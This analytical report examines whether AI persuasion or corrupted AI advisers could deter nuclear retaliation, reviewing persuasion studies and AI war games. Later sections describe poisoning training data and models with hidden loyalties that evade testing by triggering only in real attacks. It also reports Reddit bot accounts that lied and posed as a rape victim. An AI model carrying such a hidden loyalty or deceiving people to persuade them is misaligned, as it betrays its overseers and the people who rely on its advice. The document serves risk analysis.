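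McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi distinguish revenge from retaliation in which an angry person punishes a wrong proportionately and may stop once the offender admits it. In an experiment they cite on the Arab-Israeli conflict, making people angry increased their willingness to compromise, while making them hate the other side reduced it. After a small provocation, a persuader could perhaps steer angry people toward compromise. But people whose cities have just been destroyed have about as strong a reason to hate the attacker as there could be, and an apology is unlikely to help.

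Revenge also needs a target, and the same article warns that deterrence can fail against a terrorist group with no "return address". A persuader might therefore do better to confuse the leader about who is to blame than to argue that revenge is pointless. Hiding the source of a large missile attack would be hard, because satellites and radars track where missiles come from, but it might be feasible for a smuggled bomb or an act of sabotage. The leader could then retaliate against the wrong country.

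The desire for nuclear revenge may also be less universal than the theory implies. In Germany, which hosts American nuclear bombs, the public and the political elite are strongly averse to using them, even in response to a Russian nuclear strike. However, no German leader has sole authority over such weapons, and a country that chooses to build its own arsenal may be less averse to using it.

### Officials and leaders

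Post, Slovic and McDermott, in *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, argue that surveys of ordinary people are informative about presidents because leaders and generals have the same kind of brain, and expertise does not make them immune to its biases. They asked civilians and members of the military how they would feel if an adversary sharply escalated against the United States. In the military sample, 89 percent expected to feel a high level of anger and only 29 percent a high level of fear. Since anger generally makes people more willing to take risks and fear makes them more cautious, a persuader hoping for a frightened leader who wants a way out may instead face an angry one who is willing to take risks. However, people are not always good at predicting their own emotions, and a hypothetical escalation is very different from the real destruction of a city.

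Survey respondents differ from leaders in ways that may affect their decisions. Someone who fills in an online questionnaire for a small payment will not have to live with the decision. A president has advisers, has probably rehearsed, and reached office through a process that may favour certain temperaments. In *Homo Atomicus*, Harrington and Downer question whether behavioural economics can be applied to nuclear strategy in this way at all. The few direct comparisons have produced mixed results. In the Estonian scenario, automation changed what the public believed about Russia, but it changed what members of parliament were willing to do.

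*The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* raises a different objection, that strategists rely too heavily on leaders wanting to preserve their states and their own lives. Some people value their ideals more. According to McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi, Fidel Castro would have launched a suicidal nuclear attack on the United States in 1962 if he had controlled the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Such a leader would give little weight to an argument based on the number of lives at stake.

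In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) surveyed British members of parliament and government employees in policy roles in Britain and the United States, varying how strongly the public in each scenario supported a nuclear strike. In the scenario of an Iranian chemical attack, public support made participants significantly more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first. The results were weaker in the scenario where North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports that public opinion in the North Korean scenario influenced the British officials but had no statistically significant effect on the American officials or the members of parliament.

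Smetana and colleagues suggest that other considerations take over once someone has broken the taboo on nuclear use. If so, a propaganda campaign like the one Bostrom imagined would have less influence on retaliation than on almost any other nuclear decision.

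## What experiments on AI persuasion show about hostile leaders

Researchers have paid tens of thousands of ordinary people to discuss politics with a chatbot, and measured how far their opinions moved. Nobody has run such an experiment on a leader who is deciding whether to retaliate. In text conversations, AI now changes more people's minds than expert human persuaders do. Whether it could do the same to a hostile leader depends on what produces the effect and how much of it would remain outside a paid survey.

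### The main experiments

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive. British participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers counted 76,977 participants, although Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, gives more than 42,000, presumably because many people took part more than once.

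The average conversation moved opinions 9.4 points relative to a control group. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained a month later. The best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

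Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for a £1,000 prize. The participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

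| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

Of the participants who initially opposed a statement, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

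Most of these effects had worn off when the researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders still had a detectable effect on donations.

Opinions about a well-known election were harder to move. Smithsonian magazine describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved almost four points towards her. Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. PsyPost reports that about a third of the shift remained weeks later. Even these smaller effects compare well with ordinary campaigning. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen,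 Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people.

The evidence on tailoring arguments to the individual is mixed. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and party, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were about 81 percent higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, its advantage was not statistically significant. But Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalisation in their much larger 2025 experiments and found an average gain of only 0.4 points. These results may not apply to leaders, since an intelligence service would know far more about a president than his age and party.

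Two experiments tested covert persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

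The other covert test ran without authorisation on a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change them. The Decoder reports that University of Zurich researchers posted 1,783 AI-written comments over about four months. Users credited 137 of them, or one in 13, with changing their view, and the personalised comments did best. According to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), this put the AI accounts at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. The accounts also lied freely, in one case posing as a rape victim. Covert AI may have done so much better here than in the eight-week experiment because these users had asked for an argument.

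### What drives the effects, and what they cost in accuracy

Both of Hackenburg's projects suggest that AI's persuasiveness depends on the number of factual claims it makes in a conversation. In the 2025 project, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than telling it to use stories or appeal to moral values. In the 2026 project, AI replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

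The number of claims may matter less for some beliefs. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories. Halving the length of the conversation cut the number of claims by about a third but did not detectably weaken the persuasive effect. Forbidding the AI to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments did weaken it. A few good facts may be enough to damage a conspiracy theory, whereas an opinion on tax policy rarely depends on any particular fact.

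Persuasive models also tend to be less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 81 percent of all claims passed fact-checking, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78 to 62 percent when its instructions emphasised information. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate. Lying does not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one told to use real ones. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

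Inaccurate claims did the persuader little harm, because participants hardly noticed them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. A leader's staff, however, could check the claims, and one exposed lie might permanently discredit the source. An attacker might therefore have to tell the truth most of the time, which would limit what it could argue for. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that instructing a model to give only accurate information made it far worse at spreading conspiracy beliefs. The same restriction should make it hard to convince a leader that a real attack is not happening. It would interfere much less with arguing that retaliation saves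 nobody, since that can be true.

### From a paid participant to a hostile leader

If a leader were as easy to convert as the participants who began by opposing a statement, persuasion would have a 48 percent chance of success, which would roughly halve the probability of retaliation. In the previous section's game, an attack still had an expected loss at that probability. So even at the laboratory success rate, an attacker could not safely strike first and rely on persuasion to prevent retaliation. Persuasion might still help win concessions in peacetime, when failure would have milder consequences.

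The result probably won't fully carry over to hostile leaders, first because a leader may not be willing to talk. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Experiments pay people to complete the first step. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls this "easy-mode persuasion" and cites an American campaign whose chatbots texted voters, of whom only 1.7 percent replied. A president is harder to reach than a voter, because aides decide what he reads and whom he meets, and he can refuse a rival's call.

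Better AI could help an attacker reach a leader indirectly, for example through a friend or a chatbot that his speechwriter uses. But open conversation is the kind of persuasion that worked, and a leader can refuse it, while covert persuasion barely worked. The eight-week experiment does not settle whether covert persuasion would work on a leader. Its chatbot argued only when the topic arose naturally, and a head of government would probably discuss war with an assistant more often than most people discuss economic policy.

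Knowing that they are talking to an AI does not seem to protect people from being persuaded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which everyone talked to the same AI, but some participants believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. The topics were trivial, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A leader who knew that the AI worked for an enemy would probably be harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even brief teaching about AI persuasion gives people some protection, and a leader's security staff would give much stronger warnings. Better AI could invent more convincing online identities, but it would have more trouble influencing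 a leader who relies on people he has known for twenty years, because it would first have to win over one of them.

Better AI can do less about the stakes than about the other differences between these experiments and persuading a hostile leader. Nobody in the experiments risked more than £1. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but the conversations that changed opinions most were not reliably the ones that changed behaviour. A leader could agree that nuclear revenge is pointless and still order it. An attacker could lower the stakes by advancing in small steps (salami tactics), but not when the aim is to stop retaliation.

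AI also persuades people less when they already hold firm views, though it still has some effect. For part of the 2025 study, the researchers chose issues on which the public did not already lean strongly to one side. Supporters of Trump and Harris, who had firmer views, moved much less. Conspiracy believers are the main counterexample. Linch cites an earlier experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 20 percent, with the effect still present two months later. Those believers were wrong about facts, and the AI could show them that they were. Better AI might do the same for a leader who overestimates his army, but facts would have less effect on one who wants revenge or believes that honour requires him to strike back.

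Participants also faced the persuader alone, whereas a leader can ask an adviser to answer the argument. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the effect of an AI that had promoted a conspiracy theory. An attacker would have to keep the leader from consulting anyone, or persuade the advisers as well. Whether better AI could do either depends largely on how good the advisers' own AI is.

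Finally, the leader may have too little time to be persuaded, or enough time for the effect to fade. AI's advantage comes from supplying a lot of text quickly, but an American president deciding within six minutes of a warning would be listening to officers on a conference call. If the persuader starts months earlier, the effect has to last until the decision. Better AI could probably help by staying in contact. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that AI does not tire and can talk for as long as its human partner wishes. Nobody has tested whether months of open conversation would build up a large effect or keep producing the same temporary one.

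### How Reagan changed his mind

Ronald Reagan's presidency shows that a leader's thinking about nuclear war can change, though it may take years. He called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983, and in October 1986 he and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons at Reykjavík.

Several events in between affected him. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. That autumn the Pentagon briefed him on its plans for nuclear war, which he found sobering. In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, reported that Moscow had feared the exercise might be cover for a real attack, and British intelligence passed this on to Washington.

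In January 1984 Reagan gave a more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. He also began meeting with Suzanne Massie, a writer on Russian culture who held no government post. He first met Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985, where they jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

Historians disagree about how much Reagan changed. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), argues that he reversed his policy within a few months, before Gorbachev came to power. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), argues that Reagan had hated these weapons for decades. Reagan had already said in 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won, which partly supports Lettow. If Lettow is right, the events of 1983 made Reagan feel more urgency about something he already believed, which is much easier than converting an opponent.

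Reagan responded to a film, a briefing from his own side, a secret report and people he came to like, and little of this resembled a debate with a chatbot. Gordievsky's information was convincing partly because Moscow had not meant Washington to have it. An attacker could try to imitate that by planting a false secret for the rival's spies to find, though intelligence agencies know this trick and look for it.

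Reagan also kept his nuclear deterrent despite three years of influence. He would not accept limits on his missile defence programme even in exchange for abolishing nuclear weapons, and he never publicly gave up the threat to retaliate. The case is much better evidence that influence can bring a leader to negotiate than that it can keep him from retaliating after an attack.

### AI advisers as protection

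*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a leader's own AI advisers could protect him from a persuasive enemy, because he would trust them more and they would have the advantage of arguing for the truth.

The experiments only partly support the second reason. When Costello and colleagues had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans, they found that the truth had no consistent advantage in shifting average belief, though the honest version produced more large changes in belief. An adviser could still help by checking claims that the leader cannot judge for himself. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, an AI fact-checker's ratings agreed closely with those of professionals (a correlation of 0.84), whereas participants in the 2026 experiments hardly noticed false claims.

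Fact-checking doesn't protect a leader against a true argument. If the enemy says that retaliation would save nobody, an honest adviser might have to agree. It could add that the enemy benefits from saying so, or that a reputation for giving in invites further attacks, but the leader would then be weighing two reasonable arguments.

An adviser may also be too weak. In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) doubts that a "guardian-angel AI", which compares offers and negotiates on a person's behalf, could keep up with smarter systems whose gains bring them still more money and influence. Tests between models partly support this worry. In one setting reported in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), the measured effect of persuasion was 0.57 when Anthropic's Opus 4.6 tried to sway its smaller model Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.145 when one copy of Sonnet tried to sway another. However, a more capable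 model is not always much more persuasive. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an effect of only 0.165 on Sonnet, and in another setting neither Opus nor a second copy of Sonnet had any effect on Sonnet.

The adviser has an easier job than the persuader in one respect, because it only has to detect an attempt to influence the leader and recommend that he stop listening, without having to win the argument. A fairly weak system might manage this if the attempt were open, but a superintelligent attacker would presumably disguise it. A government could also adopt rules that do not depend on outthinking the attacker, such as barring the leader from private conversations with outside AI.

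A leader who distrusts his AI may ignore a correct warning, while one who trusts it completely is vulnerable if an enemy corrupts it, as the next section discusses. A state without its own AI industry faces both problems because it would have to buy its protection from abroad, possibly from the country it fears.

### Is there an upper limit?

The best evidence for a limit on AI persuasion is how slowly it has grown with model size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that using ten times as much computing power in training adds about 1.6 points. At that rate, another 40 points would take 25 tenfold increases. They also cite theories of communication under which psychology sets a hard limit on how far people can be persuaded.

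Reading speed also limits how much AI can persuade. In the 2026 experiments, AI sent roughly 1,900 words in a typical 14-minute conversation. Someone who reads 250 words a minute could read about 3,500 in that time. Going from 12 claims to 37 had added about 4 points. If the number of claims rose in proportion to the number of words, and equal percentage increases in claims had equal effects, filling the full 14 minutes would add only about 2 more points. A superintelligence that persuaded in the same way as present models would therefore be only slightly more persuasive.

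It might persuade in other ways, though. Training already matters more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also had a small model draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one that a second model predicted would work best, which raised its effect from about 6 points to 9. Experiments may also understate what AI can do, because ethics rules forbid the lies and false identities that the Reddit accounts used. Linch nevertheless judges that present AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in a broad sense, including diplomacy and building relationships, so it could still improve a lot before it reaches the level of the best humans.

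Binder makes the strongest argument against a low limit. He thinks most persuasion works by showing people that something is in their interest, and that the easiest way to do this is to find something that really is in their interest. His example is Lyndon Johnson, who became powerful in the US Senate by working out what each senator wanted and arranging trades of committee seats, votes and campaign money. Many senators disliked and distrusted him. An AI that understood what thousands of people wanted could find far more such deals, and limits on human gullibility would not restrain it because it wouldn't have to fool anyone.

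This also partly answers the objection that a hostile leader would distrust the source, since he can accept an offer from someone he dislikes if he can check that it is good. Such deals could lead towards political capture, as the Omegas' spending does in Tegmark's story. They would be much less useful after a nuclear attack, because the leader would have lost most of what the attacker could have offered to protect or improve, and would have to rely on the promises of the government that had just attacked him.

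## What war games and experiments show about AI advisers in a nuclear crisis

AI is starting to help write the briefings that leaders receive from their own staff. If an AI system interprets the warning data and drafts the options, an enemy who can influence that system can influence the decision, even if the leader refuses all contact with the enemy. The source wouldn't make the leader suspicious, because the briefing comes from his own officers in the usual format. An AI adviser could protect him from an enemy's arguments, but it also gives the enemy a new target.

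In 2017, before today's chatbots existed, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held three workshops for nuclear specialists and AI researchers. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 an AI could advise on at least some questions of escalation without being connected to the weapons. Many of the experts feared that an enemy could subvert even a very capable adviser by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs. Geist and Lohn noted that such interference could either stabilise or destabilise the nuclear balance.

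### What nuclear states have said and done

Governments can fairly easily promise that a machine will never order a launch. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is not binding and covers only the decision. If a corrupted system convinces a president that missiles are coming and he orders a launch, the decision is still under human control.

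Stated American policy is broader. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) compared it with Chinese and Indian policy in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026). In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the US promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, repeated the promise to the Senate in March 2025. He also said that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions, and saw opportunities to bring it into nuclear systems. These plans are compatible with the promise, because an officer who approves an AI summary is in the loop even if he has no time to read what it summarises. The Trump administration published no nuclear review in 2025, and when Saalman wrote, it had not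 explicitly withdrawn the promise.

China's position on human control has become vaguer. Its arms control white paper of November 2025 calls for such control over "relevant weapons systems" without singling out nuclear ones. India says human judgement is essential in using autonomous weapons, but its UN envoys have refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons with Saalman.

Little had changed by late 2026. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, notes that governments have disavowed automated launch but have not formally committed to renouncing it. Daryl Kimball complains in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the "human in the loop" principle has no agreed definition and no means of enforcement. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at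 the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) also finds no shared understanding of "human control".

It is harder to establish what states have installed. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. A year later Kimball described the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to do so. According to The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026), SIPRI takes a middle position in its latest yearbook, that AI in nuclear command is probably still limited to support work such as maintenance and monitoring. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as AI. Agahi notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches.

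There is clearer evidence of AI use in the offices around the nuclear forces. In December 2024 the Pentagon announced trials of generative AI, which can write text, for 15 uses, including command and control and decision support. American nuclear weapons laboratories use OpenAI's models. A Chinese military unit has ordered an AI system to process text in several languages. None of these systems sends launch orders, but all could affect what officers read.

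### War games between AI models

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how they behave in a crisis. The early experiments used models that are now obsolete. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) recounts in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario and little on the kind of opponent they faced.

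Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, then ran longer games between three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear superpower. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve games had a deadline in the scenario, and the other nine were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns.

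In each turn, the model on each side assessed the situation and its opponent, forecast the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Neither side saw the other's move until both had chosen. The models chose from about 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out strategic nuclear war. Each nuclear action carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that escalated it by one to three levels. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

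In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic attack.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a strategic threat | Games with strategic nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
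| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Gemini chose strategic nuclear war once. The accident rule produced the other two cases, by pushing GPT-5.2 up from less extreme choices.

GPT-5.2 reacted most strongly to the deadlines. In open-ended games it used nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every match against other models. With a deadline it used them in every game and usually won. In one game it was cautious for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign on the 19th. Gemini had just cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through on threats as a reason to expect a conventional attack.

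No model ever chose any of the eight available actions that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes for which Payne could see the response, and after only 18 percent of those that reached the level of tactical nuclear use. This is the closest the games come to testing retaliation, and it suggests that an uncorrupted model of this generation would not readily advise a leader against retaliating.

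The rules explain part of the aggression. Territory shifted each turn towards the side that had escalated further, so a side that conceded usually lost territory. Victory depended on territory, not on how many people survived. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the scenarios may have caused some of the change.

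A more detailed set-up gave milder results. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay argues that Payne's abstract scenarios reveal little about real escalation. Keay gave a model military doctrine, historical cases and findings from human war games, then ran it hundreds of times on specific conflicts, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. The simulated leaders tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a regional war, not when their state was about to collapse. The strikes were usually limited, and most of the wars ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Keay's summary does not give rates for these outcomes, so they can't be compared numerically with Payne's.

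All these models played leaders, whereas this route around retaliation depends on a model that advises one. No human in Payne's games could overrule a bad choice. But the results still matter for an adviser because the same model behaved very differently when its circumstances changed. An attacker who cannot alter the model itself could try to change the information it receives. Keay's method suggests another weakness, since a model that reasons from a library of doctrine and past cases depends on the people who choose the library's contents.

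The most encouraging result for an attacker comes from a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. The game ran its full 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and displays of force, even though one side slowly lost territory throughout. An adviser that tolerates slow losses like this is close to what salami tactics require. However, the same model became far more aggressive under a deadline, and leaders responding to a real nuclear warning would also face a deadline.

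### How much people trust a machine's advice

Corrupting an AI adviser helps an attacker only if people follow its advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how readily people do so in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its help. People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's judgement, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

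This pattern is a problem for governments because a senior official who uses a chatbot and has sat through a few briefings on AI may well belong to the overconfident middle group. Specialists could correct him, but only if they are included in the discussion. The experiment differed greatly from a nuclear crisis, however, because the participants were ordinary adults who risked nothing by being wrong, and nobody was trying to deceive them through the AI.

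Stress is likely to strengthen the bias, as Shanahan warns. According to SIPRI (2025), an AI recommendation that gives no clear reasons can also make a decision-maker more inclined to act. That would help someone trying to provoke a launch but hinder someone who wanted the leader to do nothing.

Stanislav Petrov, who rejected his computer's report of American missiles in 1983, could compare it with ground radar, which showed nothing unusual. The American rule that two kinds of sensor should agree provides the same kind of check. An AI that merged satellite and radar data into a single assessment could be more accurate on most days, but it would make it harder for the officer to see when the two sources disagreed. Corrupting that one system could then defeat a check that depends on the sources being independent.

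### Whether leaders would defer to AI

Many people doubt that any leader would let AI influence a decision about nuclear war. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that political leaders rarely lack confidence in their own judgement and would not hand over the most important decision of their lives or follow a machine against their own views. On this account, Biden and Xi agreed so easily to keep that decision in human hands because neither had ever considered doing otherwise.

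Law and military practice also suggest that humans will keep control of nuclear decisions. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop. In China, one man holds launch authority and has strong reasons to keep it. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. AI is also less useful to armed forces in nuclear war than in conventional war, because most nuclear targets are large, fixed and chosen in advance. Only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all of the time, so a president who proposed giving it a nuclear role would lose public support.

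These are good reasons to expect that no leader will delegate a launch or take nuclear advice directly from a chatbot. They are much weaker reasons to expect that leaders won't rely on AI indirectly. Suppose an analyst uses a language model to summarise several hundred intercepted messages. Her office puts the summary into its daily report, an adviser condenses the report into a paragraph, and the leader reads the paragraph. He trusts the adviser, who trusts the office. The model's selection of messages has then influenced what the leader reads, even though nobody has deferred to AI on nuclear use.

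Shanahan regards this as the less understood danger. He warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped their understanding of events, since its output can reach nuclear planners without a label. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. In September 2026 he went further, arguing in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) that the gravest AI risks to nuclear operations may come from systems that have no authority over weapons but shape what commanders believe to be true. The survey of Chinese military requests does not rule out this risk, because a tool for summarising intelligence would not count as a project on nuclear decisions.

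A leader who makes the final decision himself can still rely on AI for his options. Keay imagines groups of specialised models that would work like an enlarged national security staff. One might map paths of escalation, another estimate the effect of a strike, and another model how the enemy sees the situation. Keay insists that humans must still decide, but the list of options can affect what they decide. In Weiner's survey experiment, more people held back when the list included not launching. Someone who controlled which options an AI drafted might therefore change a leader's decision, even if the leader had never asked a machine for advice.

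Indirect influence weakens as it passes from person to person, because the analyst may check the summary against the messages, a second agency may reach a different conclusion, and the leader may ask how his adviser knows. An attacker would do best with questions that can't be tested quickly, such as whether a rival is bluffing or what it would accept in a settlement. A leader whose cities are burning will know it without reading a summary. The method therefore looks more useful for winning concessions before a war than for preventing retaliation after a strike.

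### How an attacker could corrupt the advice

An attacker could interfere with what a model learns, how it behaves in chosen situations, or what information it receives during a crisis.

Poisoning means planting misleading material in the data a model learns from. The civilian language models that armed forces are adopting learned largely from the open internet, where anyone can publish, so a poisoner might not have to break into a military network. The AI Frontiers commentary lists this weakness to manipulation as one reason governments will not trust AI with launch decisions. It is an equally good reason to worry about the summaries, which governments may trust. But an attacker cannot easily foresee what a model will learn from a poisoned public source, or whether the rival's military will choose that model and retrain it on its own material.

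A model with a hidden loyalty would be more precise. It would work normally until a particular situation arose, then covertly favour whoever built in the loyalty. For example, it might describe an enemy's troop movements as routine or leave the strongest option off a list. Ordinary testing would miss this unless the testers happened to recreate the trigger. Countries that buy their AI from domestic suppliers face this danger too, because a disloyal employee or an intruder could tamper with the model.

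There is no public case of a model with a hidden loyalty inside a nuclear command, but ordinary training might have a similar effect without any foreign help. Payne suspects that training explains why GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games. OpenAI had trained the model on human judgements of which answers were acceptable, and he thinks this may have taught it to avoid escalation even when that meant losing.

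A small drop in the quality of a model's advice would be hard to detect. Suppose the model gave sound advice in 90 percent of ordinary cases but in only 80 percent of the cases that triggered its hidden loyalty. If each case is an independent test, an evaluator would need roughly 200 of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The evaluator would also have to know which cases to compare.

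A nuclear command can test an AI adviser in hundreds of exercises, but a model that behaved differently only in a real attack would pass them all. If it then recommended waiting during a real attack, that single recommendation would look like an ordinary judgement.

Natural variation between models would also make corruption harder to detect. In one of Payne's scenarios, a crisis over an alliance, Claude and Gemini quickly escalated to strategic threats, while GPT-5.2 stayed cautious when it played against a copy of itself. A government could compare answers from different suppliers' models, but an unusual answer would be weak evidence of tampering because uncorrupted models may disagree this much.

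An attacker can mislead an AI adviser with false images and reports without access to the model. According to the AI Frontiers commentary, AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state, including the leaders of nuclear powers, and American and Pakistani leaders have spread such images online. China has used war games to practise for battles in which each side's AI tries to distort what the other's perceives. An AI that reads thousands of reports might also mistake many copies of one invented story for wide agreement, though a careful human analyst could too.

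Fakes are better suited to misleading a leader about whether an attack was deliberate or what the other side will do next than about whether missiles are in the air, because a convincing video cannot put a missile track on a radar screen. They work best early, while officials are still forming a view and have not had time to check.

### Why corrupted advice could cause a launch

An attacker who wants to prevent retaliation needs the rival's warning system to miss a real attack, but tampering may also cause false alarms. The SIPRI report on governance warns that greater reliance on AI could increase both kinds of error. Someone who alters a warning system to overlook certain missiles cannot test the change on the rival's network with real missiles, and may discover only in a crisis that the system now mistakes something harmless for an attack.

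A false alarm also has to be believed for much less time than a false reassurance. It only has to convince one leader for a few minutes to cause a launch, while a false reassurance has to last as long as the rival's weapons survive to prevent retaliation. Explosions would end some false reassurances at once. If one had a 90 percent chance of lasting through each day, its chance of lasting two weeks would be 0.9¹⁴, or about 23 percent.

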